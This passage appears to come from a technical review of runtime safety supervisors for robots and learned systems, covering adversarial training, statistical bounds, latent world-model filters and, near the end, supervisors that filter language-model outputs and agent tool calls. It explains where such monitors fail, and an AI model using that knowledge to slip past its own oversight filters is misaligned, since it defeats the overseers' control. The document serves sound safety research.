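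Covering the TurtleBot's three state variables at the stated radius of 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million balls. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions at each center, this requires about two trillion simulated steps. Data collection took 8.7 hours, so the experiment must have used far fewer steps. The resulting γ is almost constant and allows an error of about 0.112 meters in each position coordinate per step, while the robot can move at most 0.01 meters per step. No controller could counteract a worst-case disturbance of that size, so the printed figures do not explain why this one succeeded.

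### Treating the gap as an opponent

A designer who cannot measure the error everywhere can assume a limit on it and prepare for the worst error within that limit. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) uses the max-min value function to train a controller against a disturbance network, which represents both modeling errors and outside forces. The two networks train together, and the method draws opponents from a ranking of past versions of both so that the controller does not adapt to a single opponent.

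The supervisor uses the learned controller but not the learned disturbance. It simulates the controller without disturbance, adds a feedback correction that pulls the system back toward the simulated path, and computes every state the system could reach under any disturbance within the limit. It accepts the nominal action only if all those states are safe and the corrections stay within the available control.

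The test system was a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst-case disturbance on a grid of about 91 million cells. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac chose 395 starting states from which the learned controller survived that disturbance and the task controller did not. The car stayed safe in 100 percent of runs when the supervisor checked every disturbance, 99 percent when it checked only the learned adversary's disturbances, and 94 percent when it relied on the sign of the learned value.

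The 99 percent figure overstates the learned adversary's strength, because the learned controller could survive from all those starting states. The controller fails against the true worst case from some states, and simulated runs against the learned adversary wrongly labelled 12 percent of them as safe. A weak adversary therefore makes unsafe states look safe, as does a disturbance bound set too low.

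### Walking robots under attack

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a check covering every disturbance intervened five times as often as an exact supervisor would have. The paper's own supervisor, the gameplay filter, simulates one fallback run per check, as in the basic decision cycle, but with the learned adversary attacking throughout. The fallback's target is a stable, lowered stance.

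The supervisor was built for two quadrupeds, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2, using a model with 36 state variables. Training was always on flat ground, with an adversary that could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons of force. Each of its checks looked three seconds ahead, and an ordinary laptop processor ran about 3.5 checks per second.

In the hardware tests, a person pulled the walking robot with a rope attached to a force meter, or the robot crossed a slope and foam mounds that it had never met in training. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a fall:

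| Test | Gameplay filter | Filter using the learned value | Manufacturer's controller | Task controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | 3 | 6 | Not tested | 10 |
| S40, irregular terrain | 0 | 5 | Not tested | 5 |
| Go2, tugs | 2 | Not tested | 3 | 10 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish most of these results. If the two filters were equally good, a difference as large as 3 falls against 6 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The difference on irregular terrain would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons because nobody can repeat a tug exactly.

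No tug below the training limit of 50 newtons brought down either robot while the gameplay filter was running. The weakest tug that brought down a robot was 52.7 newtons for the S40 and 104.4 for the Go2, though the Go2 also withstood one of 215 newtons. Training against an adversary worked better than training on random forces. In pulls from four directions, the S40's adversarially trained controller withstood between 100 and 150 newtons, while a controller trained on random forces withstood between 43 and 72. Each push has several parameters, so random sampling rarely hits the worst combination.

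### If the adversary is weak or the range too small

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a new adversary in simulation solely to defeat the finished gameplay filter. The share of runs without a fall was 3 percent against this adversary, compared with 84 to 89 percent under random forces. Some of the 1,000 starting states may have been ones from which no controller could prevent a fall under the worst forces. Even so, the difference shows that an adversary can find many attacks that random testing misses, and a supervisor that simulates only one learned adversary can miss them too.

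A simulated fall is stronger evidence than a simulated success because it proves that, in the simulator, some permitted force can cause a fall even if the fallback takes over after the proposed action. A success shows only that the fallback withstands the forces applied in that run. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the filter alone in a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

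Better training can reduce the problem. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training updates so that they provably converge locally, and a quadruped trained this way withstood a person's tugs better than one trained with the ISAACS method. Local convergence does not, however, rule out a stronger attack.

Even an exact worst-case check guarantees safety only if the real disturbance stays within the assumed range. The S40 completed ten safe runs on irregular terrain and the Go2 withstood strong tugs, which shows some margin beyond that range, but the results don't provide a way to predict the margin for another kind of error. The type of disturbance also matters, because a push on the torso may not reproduce the effect of a slipping foot or a delayed motor. A pessimistic assumption does not necessarily cover the real system either. Sahin and colleagues' car left the track even when the supervisor assumed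 less grip than the car had.

A filter that is robust to disturbances still needs a target where the system can stay. *Winning a Won Game* compared filters in 1,000 simulated jumps each, with a learned adversary pushing the robot. A filter that required only a safe arrival often got the robot across the gap but left it prone to falling on landing. Requiring continued safety after arrival raised the success rate significantly.

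### Bounds from sampled environments

Another approach bounds how often a policy succeeds in new environments without bounding the simulation error. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) applies this approach to a robot that navigates indoor spaces using an onboard camera. It combines a reachability-based supervisor with a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

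The engineer first fixes a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training on N sampled environments then turns P₀ into another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its policy. In a standard form of the bound, with confidence 1−δ over the choice of environments,

success rate in new environments ≥ average success rate in the N environments − √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from P₀. A policy that memorized the N environments would do well in them and badly elsewhere, but training would usually have to move P far from P₀ to produce such a policy, which would increase the penalty. The same environments can therefore be used for both training and certification, which the binomial test does not allow.

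For a success rate of 90 percent in the sampled environments, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01, the bound depends on N as follows:

| Sampled environments | Guaranteed success rate in new ones |
|---|---|
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 87% |

A binomial test on 1,000 fresh environments would guarantee about 87 percent, but the engineer would need those in addition to the training environments.

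The bound in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* also covers safety. It takes the worst-case safety within each environment and averages it over all environments. Hsu, Ren and colleagues studied two types of indoor environment with different degrees of photorealism, then ran a quadruped in real indoor spaces and reported strong generalization.

A small number of hardware runs can contradict such a bound more easily than confirm it. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 72 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the result is consistent with a guaranteed rate of 82 percent but does not establish it. The bound applies to real buildings only if they resemble new draws from the distribution that supplied the samples. If the samples are simulated, that distribution includes how the camera images look and how the robot moves, so the bound assumes that the simulator resembles reality in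 both respects.

A supervisor can also be built from samples instead of a known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to learn a range for each transition probability, with a stated confidence, and build a supervisor for all probabilities within those ranges. They prove that it permits exactly the policies that are safe for all of these probabilities.

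Suppose that 800 of 1,000 observed steps by the robot on a row of four cells went toward the target. A standard inequality then shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true probability of a step toward the target is at least 0.757. Using this lower bound instead of 0.8 reduces the guaranteed chance of success from 95.2 to 92.8 percent. If the samples come from the real machine, the guarantee applies to that machine as long as its probabilities do not change.

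### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap and may be biased, while hardware trials are expensive and show the true rate. An engineer can combine them by running n trials in pairs, with the same starting conditions in the simulator and on the machine, and N further trials in the simulator alone. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ average of the N simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs

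Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average no matter how poor the simulator is. The simulator's quality affects only how much hardware time the method saves.

Suppose the real machine succeeds in 90 percent of trials, so a single real result has a variance of 0.09. If simulator and machine disagree in 4 percent of pairs, the difference between them has a variance of at most 0.04. With N very large, the engineer then needs less than half as many hardware trials for the same precision. If they disagree in 10 percent of pairs, the variance is between 0.09 and 0.10, and using the simulator doesn't reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

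Pairing hardware trials with simulated ones helps little with rare failures, which matter most for safety. Suppose the machine and the simulator both succeed in all of 100 paired trials. At 95 percent confidence, the rate at which the machine fails where the simulator succeeds could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even if millions of further simulated trials succeed, the bound on the real failure rate stays at about 3 percent, which the 100 hardware trials would have given without a simulator.

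An earlier method bounds the worst test condition instead of the average. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give each run a margin that is positive if the robot meets its specification, and average the margins over random noise in each test condition. The lowest average margin on the real robot is at least the lowest in simulation minus the largest difference between the two in any one condition. If the lowest simulated average is 0.3 and the largest difference is 0.2, the real robot's average margin is at least 0.1 in every test condition.

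An optimization program searches for both extremes, but only the search for the largest difference requires the robot to walk. Akella and colleagues used the method on a quadruped in several environments. The guarantee requires a known limit on how irregularly the margins vary with the test conditions. Like the Lipschitz bound in ForeReach, that limit has to come from outside the data.

### When conditions change

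The methods differ in how much real data they use and in what makes their guarantees invalid:

| Method | Data from the real machine | Guarantee | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 100 to 600 single steps | Most one-step errors are below Λ | Steps unlike the sampled ones, or a changed machine or floor |
| Gap function | None so far | The simulator's average next state is close to the model's | A machine that differs from the simulator |
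| Check of all disturbances | None, apart from any used to choose the range | Safety against every disturbance in the range | A disturbance outside the range |
| Gameplay filter | None, apart from any used to choose the range | None, beyond the one simulated attack | An attack the adversary did not learn |
| PAC-Bayes bound | None if the sampled environments are simulated | An average success rate in new environments | A different mix of environments |
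| Paired trials | A limited number of full runs | An average real success rate | A changed policy, machine or mix of tasks |

Suppose a quadruped certified on tiled floors is moved to a building where a tenth of the rooms have thick carpet. Akella and colleagues' bound is no longer valid there, but an engineer could measure another 100 steps on carpet fairly quickly. A supervisor trained against an adversary needs no change if the carpet's effect stays within the assumed range, but an engineer cannot use simulated runs to check whether it does.

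A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if carpeted rooms are as common in deployment as they were in the sampled environments. But the bound applies to the average, so a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 90 percent could still fall in every carpeted room if those rooms make up no more than 10 percent of environments.

A supervisor can also adjust to new conditions as they arise. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* describes a safety filter for quadrupeds, tested on a Unitree Go1, that computes its safety value from an estimate of the current disturbance and lidar detections of new obstacles. The estimate replaces a fixed bound on the disturbance, but the filter can estimate a disturbance only after it has begun to act. The robot therefore needs enough margin to stay safe until the estimate is accurate, and choosing that margin still requires a bound on how large the disturbance can be and how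 suddenly it can change.

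## Errors in perception, learned world models and timing

The supervisor's proof requires an accurate simulator, and its third premise is that the supervisor knows the current state and finishes its check on time. The proof also takes the failure set as given, so it shows only that the system stays out of the set the engineers specified. These assumptions may not hold when the system uses cameras and neural networks.

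### Sensing with a statistical guarantee

A sensing error makes the supervisor check the wrong state. In the one-variable example, suppose the state is 0.51 but the sensor reports 0.49. If the nominal controller proposes u = 0, the supervisor predicts 0.4999 and accepts, although at 0.51 the fallback can no longer hold the system against the worst disturbance. If the sensing error has a known limit, the supervisor can check every state within it. Li and colleagues' certificates allow this because they cover whole balls of states, but neural networks that detect obstacles have no known limit on their error.

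Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, derive a statistical bound on the errors of a network that draws boxes around obstacles. They collect a few hundred environments, for instance 400, in which they know where the obstacles are. In each one, they run the detector from many robot positions and record how much they must enlarge the boxes to cover every obstacle from every position. They then use split conformal prediction to turn these amounts into a single enlargement for new environments. With 99 percent confidence, the enlarged boxes fail to cover an obstacle in at most a fraction ε of new environments, so a planner that is safe when the boxes cover every obstacle collides in at most that fraction. With 400 environments, ε cannot be lower than about 1.1 percent at this confidence, even if the engineer uses the largest enlargement recorded.

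Taking the worst position in each environment makes the method conservative, but calibrating on the average position fails because the planner reacts to the enlarged boxes and drives the robot to different positions from those in the calibration data. In 100 new simulated environments, the average-position version missed obstacles more often than allowed at every ε tested, while the worst-case version stayed within its bound. In simulation and on a quadruped walking among chairs, the method improved safety by up to 40 percent over the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the robot's position is known, that obstacles stand still and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration environments. In practice, it covers a fixed sample of positions that the planner may use, not every position in the environment.

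### Supervisors that work from camera images

Boxes around obstacles do not describe a bag whose contents are about to spill. For such cases, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace every part of the reachability computation with a learned one:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state.
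2. A world model predicts the next latent state ẑ from z and a control u.
3. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. A value network learns from runs that the world model predicts, so the robot does not have to fail again to train it.

The value network solves Hsu and colleagues' discounted equation without the target:

V(z) = (1−γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of expected V(ẑ) }

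The supervisor accepts an action if V(ẑ) exceeds a small threshold and otherwise applies a learned fallback.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid computation gives the correct answer. The camera-based network labelled 1.4 percent of the true failures as safe and 2.7 percent of the safe states as unsafe. For a network given the exact state and dynamics, these figures were 5.0 and 1.0 percent. The 2,000 random training runs covered the small arena well. When the researchers removed all right turns from the data, the supervisor became too cautious, labelling states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

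In a hardware test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. The nominal controller had learned from demonstrations with the bag sealed shut, so it tended to lift the bag by the wrong end. Over 15 runs with each setup, the supervisor reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, which must mean a drop from 11 to 4.

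The classifier also determines what counts as failure. People labelled the Skittles images for visible spills. If a harm does not show in the images, or nobody labelled it, the value network treats the states that lead to it as safe. A measured false-success rate won't reveal this mistake if the same labels define success in the test. Nakamura and colleagues therefore limit any assurance to the robot's representation of the world.

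In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), users state the constraint in ordinary language. A single trained filter enforced several constraints about as well as separate filters built for each one. But it did not guarantee any of them, and it did worse on constraints unlike those in its training data.

### How an optimistic prediction becomes a false success

Missing data about a hazard can make the supervisor overconfident. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a car must avoid two regions, and the training images never show it inside one of them. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car jumps out to a safe position. The classifier correctly labels this predicted state safe, but the prediction itself is wrong.

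The value equation takes the maximum over controls, so a state gets a positive value if even one control's outcome is wrongly judged safe. Training then passes that value back to earlier states, which spreads the error. The value may be far above zero, in which case a slightly stricter threshold will not catch the mistake.

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the same next latent state and measures how much they disagree. The measure subtracts the randomness that each network expects on its own, so a noisy but familiar event does not count as unfamiliar. With D for the disagreement, ε for a threshold and κ for a positive scale factor, the safety margin becomes

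min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − D) }

Entering an unfamiliar situation now counts as a failure, and the value network learns to steer away from it in advance. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on familiar runs. This limits how often the supervisor mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it makes the opposite error.

They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

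| Supervisor | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Camera-based, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without subtracting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the plain camera-based supervisor when a real robot arm replayed 50 Jenga moves that had brought the tower down. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations too, and that their statistical assurance covers only the supervisor's detector of unfamiliar transitions.

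### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. All the networks had learned from the same data, so they all underestimated the car's movement there by the same amount. Their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

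A second method, ACoFi by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, also failed. It compares the value the network assigns to an action with the value computed from the next state, and makes the supervisor stricter if the first was too optimistic. This can detect inconsistent values during a run, but a network trained on a wrong world model can produce values that are consistent and still wrong. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed.

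Cao and Bansal use the observed prediction error instead:

1. When a new image arrives, measure the distance e between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the image.
2. Choose a radius from the errors seen so far, up to a maximum set in advance on calibration runs.
3. Predict the next latent state for the proposed action, and search the ball of that radius around it for the lowest value.
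4. Accept the action only if this lowest value exceeds the threshold.

The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the program adjusts which quantile it uses. A step is a miss if the error exceeds the radius and a hit otherwise. Let α be the allowed share of misses. The program uses the 1 − a quantile, where a starts at α, falls by λ(1−α) after every miss and rises by λα after every hit. With the paper's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss.

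In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew and the lowest value in it fell. The supervisor intervened early enough to steer around the obstacle.

The method comes with a coverage bound. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of T steps in which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1−α} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_cal and α_traj are the tolerances used to set the maximum radius. On the real robot both were 0.25. For a ten-second run with 15 checks per second, T is 150 and the bound comes to 0.56. So with probability at least 75 percent, the ball misses the true latent state in no more than 56 percent of the steps. All the misses could come in the second before an accident. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may be false once the fallback starts making recovery movements that those runs did not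 contain.

A ball that always contained the next latent state would still not make the robot safe. The ball allows for one step of error, but the value network is still based on the assumption that the car will move at normal speed afterwards. A set computed for a larger disturbance would not rely on that assumption. The measured error also depends on the encoder. If neither the encoder nor the world model registers a glass door, the predictions will match the observations until the robot hits it. Cao and Bansal state that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees".

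In one simulation, Cao and Bansal tested their method on a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an unaltered world model, their method had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then created mismatches by halving or doubling the model's time step, or by delaying the images by two or four steps. Under these conditions, their method succeeded most often and failed much less often than ACoFi or the plain camera-based supervisor.

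UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because it classified many ordinary contacts as unfamiliar and kept handing control to the fallback. Cao and Bansal's own method also left more tasks unfinished under these conditions. They argue that stalling is the less serious error, since a failure is irreversible and a robot that has stopped can continue. By that standard, UNISafe is the better choice wherever a failure is much worse than a stalled task.

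In the hardware experiment, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recorded throws under three conditions with each of four supervisors, making 480 runs. With ordinary throws, every supervisor prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain supervisor and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps late, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the next best supervisor. Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe's networks do not flag late images as unusual because the images still look familiar. The replays followed fixed commands, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation.

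### Late images and late decisions

The robot ran at 15 steps per second, so the delayed images were two thirds of a second old. Delay does damage even when the model and the supervisor's decision are both correct. Suppose that in the one-variable example the fallback's command takes effect k steps after the measurement, and until then the nominal controller pushes outward at full strength with the worst disturbance. The state then follows x⁺ = 1.01x + 0.015, and the fallback can still recover only if the measured state was below

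2 / 1.01ᵏ − 1.5

The limit is 0.5 without delay, 0.480 with one step of delay, 0.403 with five steps, and 0.311 with ten. An engineer who knows the longest possible delay can have the supervisor simulate the actions already on their way to the motors and begin its check from the resulting state. This makes the check somewhat less accurate, because simulating those steps also adds error.

A careful check can cause delay. Cao and Bansal's search for the lowest value raised the average time per decision to 39.6 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 17 to 18 for the other methods. That average fits within the 66.7 milliseconds between steps, but the proof needs an upper limit. If a hazard appears just after the camera takes an image, the robot cannot respond until the next image has arrived and the supervisor has processed it, about 106 milliseconds later. In that time,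 a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels 11 centimeters, and a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 3.2 meters.

The machine also keeps moving between the states that the supervisor checks. If its speed is at most v and the checked states are Δt apart in time, every point on its path lies within vΔt/2 of a checked state. When the safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, requiring it to exceed vΔt/2 at every checked state keeps the whole path clear of obstacles. At 1 meter per second and 15 checks per second, vΔt/2 is 3.3 centimeters. Nakamura and colleagues note that engineers often raise the acceptance threshold to allow for delay and numerical error. The threshold on a learned value is not a distance, so engineers usually have to choose it by testing.

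### Supervising a conversation

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose using the same kind of supervisor for AI systems that talk to people. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, the chatbot suggests heating it in a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The advice looks harmless as text, but the child's next action makes it dangerous. The chatbot's reply is the control, and the person's behavior is the disturbance, which the designers limit to an allowed range.

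Three later experiments use parts of this idea. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, steer a language model away from offensive text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, supervise language models that drive, shop or advise a driver. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, try to keep users from becoming dependent on a chatbot. Each needs a substitute for the parts of a robot's supervisor:

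| Application | State | Failure set | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| General proposal | The AI's internal representation of the interaction | Representations in which the AI judges that a critical need may be violated | A learned model of the world and the person |
| Text generation | The network's encoding of the latest word fragment | Text that a classifier rates offensive | The language model itself |
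| Advice to a driver | A text description of the scene | A collision or leaving the road | A driving simulator, with a language model as the driver |
| Companion chatbot | An estimated stage of dependence, from 0 to 4 | Stage 4, where the chatbot displaces human relationships | Assumed probabilities of moving between stages |

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the supervisor's guarantee also holds for the general proposal, provided that the person always acts within the allowed range. But the theorem covers only the AI's internal representation, and a person can suffer harm that the representation does not capture. They distinguish failures in the representation from actual failures, and expect that learned systems will support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

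Karnik and Bansal avoid the hardest problem by leaving the user out. They use the language model itself as the simulator and run it without randomness, so the predicted text is the text it would produce. They do compress the state, which describes only the latest fragment even though the next word depends on everything written so far. The classifier that defines failure also scores the final results, so their tests cannot show whether the classifier captures what people find harmful. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also filters text as the model produces it, and addresses the false-failure side of the problem by bounding the rate of unnecessary interventions.

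Pandya and colleagues trained their supervisor on the consequences of actions. In tests with a simulated car steered by a language model, the supervisor's learned recovery policy, acting alone, reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a policy that knew the exact state. The supervisor's monitor was less reliable, labelling as safe 44 percent of the proposed actions from which the recovery policy then failed.

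In the advice task, the supervisor could only advise a simulated driver, and the researchers told the supervisor which maneuver was correct. It reduced failures from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. When the driver was instructed to follow only urgent advice, failures fell much less, from 67.8 to 57.1 percent, so the supervisor's effectiveness depended heavily on how the driver was assumed to respond to advice.

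Picano and Niyato make such assumptions explicit. Before each reply, their program checks whether some sequence of future replies keeps the probability of reaching stage 4 within eight turns below a limit, for each of three candidate models of the user. In 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns, with a limit of 5 percent and plans two replies long, 2.7 percent of users reached stage 4. A filter that remembered the conversation but did not plan ahead did about as well, at 3.3 percent. When protective replies had less effect, however, 17.8 percent of users reached stage 4 with the filter, compared with 2.7 percent with the planner.

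These users follow the model that the supervisor assumes, or one close to it. Some of the model's parameters come from studies of real conversations, but the literature gives no probability that a user becomes more dependent after a neutral reply, so Picano and Niyato set it to 6 percent before adjusting for the type of user. The candidate models vary the parameters by up to 25 percent, so this probability ranges from 4.5 to 7.5 percent. The data don't show that real users fall in that range. Picano and Niyato write that the model still needs validation on long-term interaction data.

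Software tools are easier to model than people because logs record what a tool did after each call, so engineers can count the outcomes. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of an agent's tool calls to bound the risk of irreversible harm in a task of limited length. The bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every controller that the filter admits. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language models.

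Nobody has a validated error bound of this kind for a model of a person. Engineers can measure a robot's state and repeat a trial, but there is no agreed way to measure a person's state of mind, and an exact repetition is impossible because the person remembers the first trial. Picano and Niyato found no public data that label messages by stage of dependence, so they had a language model write the examples. The states that matter most are close to serious harm, and researchers cannot ethically put people in them to collect data.

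Outside evidence does not make up for the missing measurements either. For a car, equations of motion with known tolerances can bound the error where measurements are missing, but psychology has no comparable equations for one person's reply to one sentence. If the designers allow for any behavior at all, no state counts as safe, because a child might put a metal bowl in the microwave whatever the chatbot writes. Any narrower range is an assumption about people, and the guarantee no longer holds for a conversation if the user acts outside that range.
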